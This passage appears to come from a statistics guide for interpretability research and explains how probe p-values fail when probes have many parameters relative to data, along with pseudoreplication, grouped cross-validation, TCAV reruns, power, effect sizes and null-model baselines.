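Even a correct model can give wrong p-values if it has too many parameters for the amount of data. Wilks's theorem and the usual standard errors assume that the number of parameters stays fixed while the number of observations grows. That assumption is reasonable for two firing rates estimated from 200 reviews, but not for many probes. *Before the Choice* (2026), which searches for forward-looking representations in a language model, trains a probe with 5,376 inputs on 2,625 examples, so the probe has about two weights per example.

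Below, $p$ is the number of inputs to a probe (not the p-value) and $n$ is the number of training examples. Most of the failures of likelihood theory here depend on the ratio $p/n$.

### When a hyperplane separates the classes

Suppose a hyperplane, the many-dimensional version of a straight line, separates the positive reviews from the negative ones. Then for some weights $w$ and bias $b$, $w\cdot h_i + b$ is above zero for every positive review and below zero for every negative one. Doubling $w$ and $b$ leaves the hyperplane where it was but makes every prediction more confident. A positive review with a score of 2 gets a probability of 0.88, which rises to 0.98 after one doubling and 0.9997 after another. Each doubling raises the log-likelihood towards its upper limit of zero, but no finite weights reach that limit. Statisticians therefore say that the MLE doesn't exist, or that it is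 infinite. Software stops partway and reports large weights with meaningless standard errors.

Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, distinguish this complete separation from quasi-complete separation, where some points lie exactly on the hyperplane and none lie on the wrong side. The latent that fired on 10 positive reviews and no negative ones was a case of quasi-complete separation, which is why its odds ratio was infinite. The MLE exists only if every hyperplane has at least one point on the wrong side. A researcher can check this with linear programming, a standard optimisation method that either finds a separating hyperplane or shows that none exists.

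### How easily random labels separate

With enough dimensions, separation needs no relation between inputs and labels at all. In the 1960s, Thomas Cover worked out how often it happens when a fair coin decides each label. If the points don't line up in some special way, the probability is

$$P(\text{separable}) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{p}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

This is also the probability of getting at most $p$ heads in $n-1$ flips of a fair coin. About half the flips come up heads, so separation is nearly certain when $p$ is well above $n/2$ and very unlikely when $p$ is well below it. In the limit of large $n$ and $p$, the MLE is infinite if $p/n$ exceeds 1/2 and finite if it is below 1/2.

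A probe on 768-dimensional activations with 900 training sentences has a $p/n$ of 0.85. If the labels are random, the probability that the probe cannot separate them equals the probability of getting 769 or more heads in 899 coin flips, which is less than $10^{-100}$. The researcher could replace the real labels with coin flips and still train a probe to 100% training accuracy, so training accuracy is no evidence that the layer encodes anything. Random labels abruptly stop being separable as the dataset grows. They can be separated more than 99.9% of the time with 1,400 sentences, half the time with 1,538, and less than once in 10,000 tries with 1,700.

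Real signal lowers the boundary. Candès and Sur measure signal strength by $\gamma$, the standard deviation of the true log odds across examples. For Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs and balanced classes, they prove that the boundary is at

$$\frac{p}{n} = \min_t \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max(tV - Z,\,0)^2\right],$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $V$ is an example's position along the true direction, with its sign flipped if the label is negative. With no signal, $V$ is a standard normal too. The expectation is then $(t^2+1)/2$, which is smallest at $t=0$ and gives Cover's 1/2. With a very strong signal $V$ is almost always positive, so a large negative $t$ makes $tV - Z$ negative nearly every time, and the boundary drops towards zero. Intuitively, the true direction already classifies most examples correctly, and the spare dimensions only have to take care of the exceptions.

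Unbalanced classes also lower the boundary. It falls to 0.255 when the labels are independent of the inputs and 90% of them are positive. In Candès and Sur's simulations with 4,000 observations, the MLE existed in every dataset when $p/n$ was below 0.24 and in none when it was above 0.28.

A perfect fit can come from a strong signal or from too many dimensions, and the researcher can't tell which from the training data. Perfect fits are common in practice. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for separating hyperplanes in six datasets at each of 28 layers and found one in 152 of the 168 cases, though the count is approximate because the optimisation did not always converge. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows that probes can fit the training data closely and still do poorly on test data. Of its 1,272 nonlinear probes, 591 ranked the right answer among their top ten on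 at least 95% of the training examples. On test examples, 426 of those 591 did so less than half the time.

### Below the boundary

When $p/n$ is small enough for the MLE to exist, the software's output looks normal, so the errors are harder to notice. Sur, Chen and Candès (2017), in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 observations with 1,200 Gaussian inputs and labels from a fair coin. They tested every weight in 400 such datasets, which gave 480,000 p-values. Every null hypothesis was true, so 5% of the p-values should have been below 0.05, but 11.1% were. The excess was proportionally larger below 0.0001, where 0.16% of the p-values fell, about sixteen times the expected share. This matters to anyone who searches thousands of features and keeps the smallest p-values. The Bartlett correction, a classical adjustment for small samples, only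 reduced the 11.1% to 7.0%.

Sur and colleagues also prove what the right distribution is. If the labels are unrelated to the inputs, the likelihood-ratio statistic for one weight follows a rescaled chi-square,

$$T \;\to\; c\,\chi^2_1,$$

where $c$ depends only on $p/n$ and exceeds 1 whenever $p/n$ is above zero. At $p/n = 0.3$ it is about 1.5. Suppose that dropping one input from a probe of this size gives a statistic of 8.05, the value from the film-review example. The ordinary chi-square gives a p-value of 0.0045. The corrected calculation divides first, $8.05/1.5 = 5.37$, and gives 0.021. In the film-review example itself there was only one input, so the original p-value stands.

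When the inputs carry real signal, the estimated weights are also biased. Sur and Candès simulated 4,000 observations and 800 inputs with $\gamma^2 = 5$, a signal strong enough that some examples are nearly certain and many are not. The estimated weights were about 1.5 times as large as the true ones. A probe with this bias is overconfident, and would typically give about 89% to an example whose true probability is 80%. The weights for inputs with no effect had a standard deviation of about 4.75, whereas the Fisher information predicts 2.66. Statistical software computes standard errors from the fitted weights instead of the true ones. This brings them closer to 4.75, but they stayed below 4.5 in all 10,000 simulations.

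| $p/n$ | Signal $\gamma^2$ | Weights too large by | Likelihood-ratio statistic too large by | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.50 | 1.5 | 10.8% |
| 0.3 | 0 | no true effects | 1.5 | 11.1% |

The 7% is calculated from the factor next to it, and the 1.5 in the second row from the 10.8%. The first two rows have ten and five observations per parameter, respectively, and a common rule of thumb is that five or ten are enough.

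These corrections require the signal strength $\gamma$, and Sur and Candès describe a way to estimate it. The researcher draws smaller and smaller random subsets of the data and checks each for separation. The size at which half of the subsets separate gives the boundary, which is used to calculate $\gamma$. On the simulated data, this method estimated an inflation of 1.511, compared with the true value of 1.499.

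Zhao, Sur and Candès (2020), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models*, extend the theory to correlated inputs. The estimate $\hat\beta_j$ of a weight is approximately normal around $\alpha\beta_j$, where $\beta_j$ is the true weight and $\alpha$ the inflation factor, and the corrected 95% interval is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\hat\beta_j \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}\,\tau_j}\right).$$

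Here $\sigma$ comes from the same equations as $\alpha$, and $\tau_j$ is the standard deviation of input $j$ given all the other inputs. If the other inputs nearly determine input $j$, $\tau_j$ is small and the interval is wide. In their simulations at $p/n = 0.2$, the corrected test at the 5% level rejected 5.2% of true null hypotheses, while the classical test rejected 10.7%.

### Are activations close enough to Gaussian?

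The proofs assume that the examples are independent, that the logistic model is correct and that the inputs are Gaussian. Activations are not Gaussian, but simulations suggest that the results may still hold approximately. Sur and colleagues got nearly correct p-values with inputs that were each 1 or −1. Zhao and colleagues did too, with 1,454 correlated inputs that each took the value 0, 1 or 2 to imitate genetic variants.

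Those inputs all stay within narrow limits, however. Sur and Candès, like Zhao and colleagues, expect their results to carry over only to light-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are very rare. It is doubtful that the results apply to SAE latents, which may be zero on nearly every input and large on a few, or to any layer where a few activations are sometimes far larger than the rest.

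In the closest test on real activations, Gao and colleagues varied the number of training examples in 12 settings and compared a penalised probe's accuracy with a prediction based on Gaussian theory. The median correlation between the two was 0.90, although that figure uses the best-fitting penalty in each setting. This supports the idea that $p/n$ governs how well a probe does, but it doesn't show that a correction factor of 1.5 would be right for a given layer. Methods that don't need the Gaussian assumption are therefore safer.

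### Practical remedies and their costs

Testing the probe on held-out examples avoids these problems. After training, the probe is a fixed rule, so its number of weights no longer matters. If it classifies 130 of 200 independent test sentences correctly, the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 58% to 71%, whether it has 10 inputs or 10,000. The test sentences must not be near-copies of training sentences. Holding out examples leaves fewer for training, and the result applies to the probe as a whole, not to any single weight.

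Held-out log-likelihood uses more information than accuracy because it also depends on the probe's confidence. A wrong prediction made with 99.9% confidence adds about 10 bits of loss, as much as ten guesses at even odds. A probe that separates its training data and was fitted without a regularization penalty may have a very poor held-out log-likelihood even if its accuracy is decent.

A low held-out score can also mean that the probe had too few training examples. *Before the Choice* used a control task to check that its probes were sensitive enough. The score on that task rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 421 and 852. With only the first result, a researcher might have concluded that the information wasn't there.

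A penalty on large weights keeps the solution finite even when the classes separate. Gao and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the strength of an L2 penalty, which gave an average accuracy 3.5 percentage points higher than a preset penalty. It also made the probe's direction more stable. When they repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the data and retrained, the median cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90, compared with 0.81 for the preset penalty (1 would mean identical directions). However, any such penalty biases the weights towards zero.

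Researchers can also reduce the number of inputs. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the activations with their coordinates along the few directions in which they vary most. With 50 components and 900 sentences, $p/n$ is below 0.06, so the classical formulas are close to correct. But a property may lie along a direction in which the activations vary little, and PCA would discard that direction. *H-Probes* (2026), which looks for tree structures in activations, found that its probes improved as it kept more components, up to 50, but it used 10, partly because ablations based on more components were less targeted. PCA doesn't use the labels. If a researcher instead picks the 50 activations that best predict the labels, the selection can fit noise, and the small $p/n$ is misleading.

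A permutation test shuffles the labels many times, retrains the probe each time and counts how often a shuffled probe scores at least as well as the real one. The test doesn't assume Gaussian inputs and works for any $p/n$, but it requires training thousands of probes. It must also compare held-out scores, because in the example with 900 sentences every shuffled probe would reach 100% training accuracy, like the real one, and the p-value would be 1.

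We may also learn little from rejecting the hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the activations. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) trained probes to tell deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning tasks apart. At one layer, cross-validated accuracy was 100%, and none of 5,000 permutations matched it ($p < 0.0002$). The study then found that differences in task format explained the whole result.

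### Description length

A held-out score measures how well a probe performs after training on one amount of data. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that also accounts for how much data the probe needed to reach that performance.

They imagine two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block of labels without any compression, at $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability $q$ costs $-\log_2 q$ bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at examples $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S = n$, and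 $q_i$ is the prediction of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 q_i(y_j \mid h_j).$$

Apart from the first block, this is a sum of negative held-out log-likelihoods, because each probe predicts only labels it was not trained on. Voita and Titov call it the online code. Their blocks end at 0.1% of the data, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, roughly doubling each time.

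Suppose 800 reviews are each labeled positive or negative, and the blocks end after 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels. Sending all the labels without a probe would take 800 bits. With probes, the first block still takes 100 bits. For one layer, the later blocks take 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25 bits per label, for a total of $100 + 40 + 60 + 100 = 300$ bits. For another layer, they take 0.95, 0.8 and 0.25 bits per label, for a total of 455 bits. The final probes predict equally well, but the property was much easier to learn from the first layer.

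In a test with ELMo, an early language model, Voita and Titov probed for parts of speech and for control tags, which they had assigned to words at random. On the layer that represents words without their context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), because it had memorised the vocabulary. The description length was nevertheless much greater for the random tags, at 302 kilobits against 173. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also separated trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy did. On another layer, replacing all the weights above the word layer with random ones reduced part-of-speech accuracy from 97.8% to 95.7%, but increased the description length from 192 to 294 kilobits.

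Description length also bears on an older disagreement about how complex a probe should be. Belinkov reports that some researchers prefer simple probes, which have less room to memorise, while Pimentel and colleagues argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. With the online code, a complex probe can get a shorter description length than a simple one, but only if its better predictions on later blocks make up for its worse ones on early blocks.

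A short code can serve as a significance test that is valid for any $p/n$. Suppose a fair coin flip decides each of $n$ binary labels. The online code assigns a probability $Q$ to every possible sequence of labels, and these probabilities add up to 1, so the average of $2^nQ$ over all sequences is 1. By Markov's inequality, $2^nQ$ is at least $2^k$ for at most a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the sequences, so the code saves $k$ or more bits with probability at most $2^{-k}$. A saving of 20 bits therefore has a p-value below one in a million, provided that the researcher fixed the order of the examples, the blocks and the training method beforehand.

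The test is conservative because a probe that predicts poorly at first can use more extra bits on early blocks than it saves later. The researcher also has to train a probe for every block, and the total depends somewhat on the order and choice of blocks.

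## Counting independent observations

Every p-value and interval so far has assumed that the observations are independent, meaning that knowing one tells us nothing about the others. Interpretability data often violate this assumption, which can distort results more than most other statistical mistakes. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a researcher who counts related observations as independent can get almost any p-value.

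Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a practical guide, gives the example of a wireless experiment that sends a million packets in a single run. The packets share one network layout, one random seed and one set of radio conditions, so the experiment has only one independent replication.

Interpretability data are grouped at several levels. Tokens from one response share a topic and a style, and each token's activations carry information from the tokens before it. Responses to one prompt share the question's difficulty and vocabulary. Prompts from one template share nearly all their words.

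Suppose a latent has nothing to do with sentiment, and in each 100-token review it is active on either every token or none. By chance, it is active in 52 of 100 positive reviews and 48 of 100 negative ones. If each review counts as one observation, the p-value is 0.57. If each of the 20,000 tokens counts as one, the rates are still 52% and 48%, but the test statistic is a hundred times larger and the p-value falls to about 0.00000002, even though the extra tokens add no information.

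*Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) has 90 paired results for each comparison, but many are related, and some pairs are just two readings of the same trained network. The study finds a significant difference when it treats all 90 as independent, but not when it groups related results together, which leaves about a tenth as many observations.

### Leakage between folds

Related observations also distort tests of probes. In cross-validation, a researcher splits the data into parts called folds. For each fold, the researcher trains a probe on the other folds and tests it on that one. If related examples land in different folds, the probe can score well because its test examples resemble its training examples.

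One demonstration collected the layer-10 activations of R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, at every token of its responses to 50 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. This gave more than 10,000 examples. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which scatters each response's tokens across the folds, a logistic regression identified which of the 50 responses a token came from with over 90% accuracy, compared with 2% by chance.

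Now suppose the researcher wants to know whether activations partway through a response predict that the final answer will be wrong. A response is right or wrong as a whole, so all its tokens have the same label. A probe trained on some of a response's tokens can identify which response the other tokens come from and output its label, without any information about correctness. Even if the 50 labels were assigned by coin flip, a probe that identified the response 90% of the time and guessed otherwise would be 95% accurate. A linear probe can fit such labels, as it can fit random ones, because it has far more dimensions than there are responses to separate.

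Grouped cross-validation prevents this by keeping all tokens of a response in the same fold, so the probe's expected accuracy on coin-flip labels would be 50%. The right grouping depends on the claim. If the model answered each question several times and the claim is about new questions, all responses to a question belong in the same fold. For a claim about new templates, all sentences built from a template belong in the same fold. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) fills 340 template contexts with pairs such as "man" and "woman", and keeps every sentence from a context in the same fold.

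Two prompts that share even one word may not be independent. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, probed language models for whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and kept prompts that share a noun in the same fold. Otherwise a probe could classify a test prompt correctly because the word "keys" also appeared in training, without finding anything that plural nouns have in common.

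Leakage can push a score below chance. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained a probe to detect when a text contradicts what a language model has memorised. The data contained each example twice, once with a contradiction and once without, so a random split often put one version in the training data and the other, nearly identical but with the opposite label, in the test data. Accuracy at one layer was 24%, and it rose to 56% when Yen kept both versions on the same side of the split.

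Biologists have a similar problem with cells descended from a common ancestor. According to *Shared clones make random cell halves look reproducible in pooled screens* (2026), agreement between random halves of one experiment measures sampling precision, not whether the experiment would reproduce.

### The design effect

How much a grouping matters depends on the size of the groups and on how similar their members are. Suppose each group has $m$ observations with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two observations in a group have correlation $\rho$, known as the intraclass correlation. The variance of a group's average is

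$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{1}{m^2}\left[m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right].$$

If the $m$ observations in a group were independent, the variance of their mean would be $\sigma^2/m$. A correlation of $\rho$ between them multiplies this variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$, which is called the design effect. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The design effect is 1 when $\rho = 0$ and $m$ when $\rho = 1$, in which case each group counts as one observation.

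Suppose the 200 film reviews cover 20 films, with ten reviews per film, and each film's reviews are either all positive or all negative. The latent might respond to a film's subject, so its responses to reviews of the same film are correlated, with $\rho = 0.2$. The design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$, so the 200 reviews carry about as much information as 71 independent ones. The likelihood-ratio statistic falls from 8.05 to $8.05/2.8 = 2.88$, and the p-value rises from 0.0045 to about 0.09. The interval for the difference in firing rates widens from between 6 and 34 percentage points to between −3 and 43.

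If the latent had nothing to do with sentiment, the uncorrected test would reject the null hypothesis about 24% of the time instead of 5%. More reviews of the same 20 films would add little information, because as $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of films divided by $\rho$, which is 100 here.

The result changes a lot if each film has five positive and five negative reviews. A film's subject then affects both firing rates equally and cancels out of the difference. If every pair of reviews of the same film has the same correlation, regardless of label, the variance of the difference is $1-\rho = 0.8$ times its value under independence. The ordinary test then gives too large a p-value, and the corrected p-value is 0.0015. Researchers who can choose their data should therefore try to get both labels from every source.

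The spread between groups gives an estimate of the intraclass correlation. Within each class, the number of firings per film, out of ten, would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 if the reviews were independent and about 2.6 if $\rho = 0.2$. The estimate is rough with only ten films per class.

Sometimes the correction for grouping barely matters. Yen's main comparison had 67 positive examples about 63 people, so almost every group contained only one example. The 95% interval for the probe's AUC was 0.866 to 0.939 with the correction and 0.863 to 0.940 without it.

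### Ways to analyse grouped data

The simplest remedy is to reduce each group to one number and analyse those numbers. For the film reviews, we would calculate a firing rate for each film and compare ten rates with the other ten using a t-test, which measures the difference between two averages in standard errors. If the rates vary as much as $\rho = 0.2$ implies, the p-value is about 0.10, slightly higher than the 0.09 above because the t-test accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only 20 numbers.

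Averaging works well when the groups are similar in size and the question is simple. It also works for correlations. A researcher who correlates two measurements across thousands of token pairs in each of 20 responses can count how many responses have a positive correlation. If 18 do, the p-value is 0.0004, however many token pairs there are. However, averaging discards differences within groups, such as the lengths of individual reviews.

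Grouped cross-validation suits probes, but it gives only a fair score, not a p-value or an interval. A t-test on the five fold scores isn't valid, because these scores aren't independent either. Any two of the five training sets share three-quarters of their data. The probe may also still learn patterns specific to the responses it trains on, though grouping prevents those patterns from raising its score.

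Researchers can use a cluster bootstrap to put an interval around a score. They redraw whole groups with replacement, recalculate the score each time, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Yen did this 2,000 times, redrawing people rather than sentences. The method works for statistics with no convenient formula, such as the AUC, and can be extended to whole circuits. It needs a fair number of groups, and with ten films per class the interval would tend to be too narrow.

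With few groups, permuting whole groups is safer. If all reviews of a film share a label, the researcher shuffles the labels among films, not among reviews. There are 184,756 ways to label ten of 20 films positive, which is enough for the test. With three positive and three negative films there are only 20 ways, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.1. If films have both positive and negative reviews, the researcher should shuffle labels within each film instead.

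Mixed-effects models suit more complicated data, with groups of unequal size, labels that vary within groups, or other variables to control for. For review $i$ of film $j$, such a model might be

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{ij} + u_j, \qquad u_j \sim N(0,\tau^2),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the latent fires and $x_{ij}$ is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. The term $u_j$ raises or lowers the log odds for every review of a film. Maximum likelihood estimates how much films vary, $\tau^2$, along with the effect of sentiment, $\beta_1$. The model can also include review length, or a second grouping such as the reviewer. In exchange, it assumes that the film effects follow a bell curve, and its standard errors are often too small when there are few groups.

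### Reruns are not sample size

A researcher can also inflate the sample size by repeating the analysis. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, which measures how much a concept such as stripes influences a classification such as "zebra". The researcher trains a linear probe to distinguish the network's activations on photographs of striped things from its activations on random photographs. The direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary is the concept activation vector. For each zebra photograph, the researcher calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which it would, and 0.5 means no consistent influence.

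Any set of photographs, even a random one, produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues add a significance test. They train the probe many times, typically 500, with new random photographs each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

But the concept photographs stay the same. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes the usual procedure as pairing one fixed concept set with a different random set in each run. For one class, Kim and colleagues used just 30 photographs per concept. The zebra photographs and the network don't change between runs either. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that the variance of the average score over $s$ runs falls as $1/s$, so adding runs can make the standard error as small as the available computing power allows.

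Suppose the scores from one set of 30 striped photographs average 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. After 20 runs the p-value is about 0.38. After 500 runs with the same average it is about 0.00001, even though the photographs are the same 30. The small p-value supports the narrow claim that these 30 photographs in this network give an average score other than 0.5. Another 30 striped photographs might have given an average of 0.48. To support a claim about stripes in general, the researcher needs several separate sets of striped photographs, with one score for each set.

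Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, applied the t-test to concepts that seemed irrelevant to the class, such as textures for great white sharks and colours for aprons. Every result was significant, though they chose these pairs by intuition, so some of the concepts may have had a slight real influence. They attribute the failure to the t-test underestimating how much scores vary when the concept is meaningless. With their alternative, a permutation test that shuffles the labels of the concept photographs, 5% of the colour tests and 13% of the texture tests were significant, and none were after correction for multiple tests. More shuffles make such a p-value more precise but don't push it steadily towards zero.

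In *$\alpha$-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) propose training a single vector on all the available photographs and estimating its uncertainty, treating the concept photographs as a random sample too. Wenkmann and Garreau instead recommend averaging several runs to get a stable score, which is sensible as long as nobody treats the number of runs as the sample size.

### One network is one observation

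For claims about networks in general, each trained network is one observation. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) applies this to reinforcement learning and calculates how many seeds are needed to compare two algorithms. Interpretability studies often count far more observations than they have networks. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) compares ways of ranking neurons across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, and its significance test treats each combination as an observation. All 156 combinations come from one network, with 52 pairs of language and attribute at each of three layers. The result may well hold for that network, but it can't show that other networks would give the same result.

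In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tests whether a direction matters within one network by comparing the effect of deleting it with the effect of deleting random directions. To test whether a component matters for networks of a certain design, Jiang instead compares separately trained networks, for example eight with the component and four without.

Jiang's results also show how uncertain an average over four networks can be. One experiment removed the directions that linear probes could use to read the answer to a simple task, and measured the fraction of above-chance accuracy the network lost. For four networks of the Mamba design, the average loss was 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.40. The 95% interval from a t-test runs from −0.17 to 1.09, which covers the whole range from no loss to complete loss. Four networks of a related design, Mamba-2, agreed closely enough to give a precise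 average of 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.03 and an interval from 0.92 to 1.02.

Jiang's larger models are a weaker sample because the four versions of each are fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, so differences among them reflect variation in fine-tuning but not in pretraining.

### How many observations are enough?

The required sample size depends on the smallest effect that the researcher wants to detect. For two firing rates, a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of independent reviews needed per class is approximately

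$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)\right]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a difference between 60% and 40% requires $7.85 \times 0.48/0.04$, or about 95 reviews per class. Detecting a difference between 55% and 45% requires about 390, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample size.

With 100 reviews per class, the film-review study would have about 82% power to detect a real difference of 20 points if the reviews were independent. The design effect of 2.8 reduces that to about 41%, so the study would miss such a difference more often than not. Reaching 80% power would take about 266 reviews per class at ten per film, or 95 per class at one per film. The second option usually takes less computing because it needs far fewer reviews, but finding that many films may take more work.

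### Significant but negligible effects

Power calculations come from fields where observations are hard to collect and the main risk is having too few. *When is Enough Enough?* (2026) points out that this reasoning fails for computer simulations, where more runs are easy to add. The same is true of running sentences through a network.

The latent mentioned earlier fires on 50.5% of positive reviews and 49.5% of negative ones. About 39,000 independent reviews per class are enough to detect this difference with 80% power. With a million per class, the p-value would be around $10^{-45}$, but labeling reviews positive when the latent fires and negative otherwise would still be correct only 50.5% of the time.

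A report should therefore give the size of the effect and its interval. Here the interval is 0.86 to 1.14 percentage points, so the difference is real but too small to be useful for detecting sentiment. It helps to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. If the threshold is 10 points, the whole interval should lie above 10, not just above zero.

The effect size also depends on the unit of analysis. If a latent is active on a random 1% of tokens in positive reviews and 0.56% in negative ones, the difference per token is less than half a percentage point. But if each review is 91 tokens long, the latent is active at least once in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. An effect size therefore means little unless the report also gives the unit.

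## Choosing what chance would look like

A large, precisely measured effect can still be unimpressive if a trivial method would also have produced it. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained a probe on a language model's activations at layer 11 to recognise which of ten emotions a text describes. The probe was right 63.6% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so a test against guessing would give a tiny p-value. But a classifier that used only weighted word counts was right 54.6% of the time, which reduces the probe's lead from 54 points to 9.

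Everyone agrees on what "no effect" looks like for a coin, but for a network there are many candidates, and most have no formula. Researchers therefore build a null model, an artificial system or dataset that lacks the claimed mechanism, and analyse it the same way as the real one.

### What each null model removes

In the table, embeddings are the vectors a network looks up for each token, and blocks are the layers that then process them.

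| Null model | Removes | Keeps | What a clearly better real result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Any link between labels and inputs | Activations, label frequencies | The activations carry some information about the label |
| Control task (a fixed random label for each word) | The meaning of the labels | The rule that a word always has the same label | The probe does more than memorise words |
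| Random embeddings (a fixed random vector for each word) | Similarities between words, and all context | Word identity | The activations hold more than which word is present |
| Fully random weights | Everything the network learned | Architecture and input text | Training made the property easier to read |
| Random blocks with trained embeddings | What the blocks learned | What the embeddings learned | Trained blocks keep or add something that random blocks lose |
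| Rotated activations | Alignment with single neurons, or with a direction chosen beforehand | All distances and angles | Those neurons or that direction are special |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What later training changed | What earlier training achieved | The property became easier to read later in training |
| Classifier on surface features | The network | Word counts, length, position | The property is easier to read from the activations than from those features |

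A probe trained on real labels usually outperforms one trained on shuffled labels easily. In *From Encoding to Generation*, a probe trained on shuffled labels was right 10.6% of the time, about as often as guessing. Shuffling can still expose errors in an analysis, provided it comes before every step that uses the labels. If a researcher picks the 50 activations that best predict the real labels and only then shuffles, only the probe trained on real labels benefits from the selection. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) shuffles the training labels, refits the probe with the same PCA rank and penalty, and tests it on unshuffled examples. This is enough as long as nobody chose the rank or penalty using the test labels.

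Networks with random weights are a harder baseline to beat, because a random layer scrambles its input but usually preserves the information in it. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) ran its search for interpretable features on untrained versions of three language models and got AUCs between 0.60 and 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained versions. It attributes the signal in the untrained models to similarities between the input embeddings, which survive the random layers.

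Rotating the activations is not a useful control for an ordinary linear probe, because retraining the probe can undo the rotation. If $R$ is a rotation, then $w\cdot h = (Rw)\cdot(Rh)$, so a probe trained with an L2 penalty (or none) on the rotated activations can learn the weights $Rw$ and make exactly the same predictions. Every rotated result would equal the real one, and the p-value would be 1. Rotation is useful for testing claims about particular neurons, or about a direction obtained separately from the probe's training. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a related control that projects the activations onto 64 random directions. Much of the information may survive this projection, so a good score afterward doesn't suggest that the original result was due to chance.

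Checkpoints from one training run share a history, so they give a time course, not independent draws from a null distribution. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) probes a model at successive checkpoints to see when distinctions such as moral ones become readable. For its hardest moral dataset, it also requires the probe to beat a word-count classifier by at least ten points.

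### One probe against several nulls

In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) compared a single probe with most of these alternatives. They ran the language model Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent that looks up users and orders by calling software tools. The probe used the activations at two calls to predict whether the earlier call's output supplied an input to the later one. They used 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 conversations and always tested the probe on a conversation it was not trained on.

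| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Activations of the trained network | 0.869 |
| 36 surface features (text overlap, tool names, position) | 0.830 |
| Five position features | 0.792 |
| Activations of an untrained network | 0.755 |
| Activations of the trained network, labels shuffled 500 times | 0.491 on average, 0.565 at most |

The lead over shuffled labels is 0.378, but it shows only that the activations contain some information about the answer. The untrained network also beat shuffled labels easily. Its embedding layer alone was close to chance, so Sun and Kazakov attribute its score to how the architecture encodes position, and calls in these conversations follow a routine order. The lead over surface features is 0.039, with a 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.063. This gap is the smallest and most informative, because it measures what the activations offer beyond those features.

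Sun and Kazakov attribute a gain of 0.131 to training, which is probably too high. They added the position features to the activations of both the trained and untrained networks, then subtracted the untrained score (0.738) from the trained score (0.869). But position alone scored 0.792, so adding the untrained activations made the predictions worse, presumably because the probe overfit to 10,240 mostly uninformative inputs. Part of the 0.131 gain comes from this drop in the baseline.

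### The Monte Carlo p-value

A single random network makes a poor baseline because scores vary from one random network to another. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) probed networks pretrained on brain-wave recordings and compared them with untrained copies. Two untrained copies of the same design differed in score by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 in the worst case. On one task, pretraining raised the scores of five of the six networks by 0.032 to 0.065. With one untrained copy per network, the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

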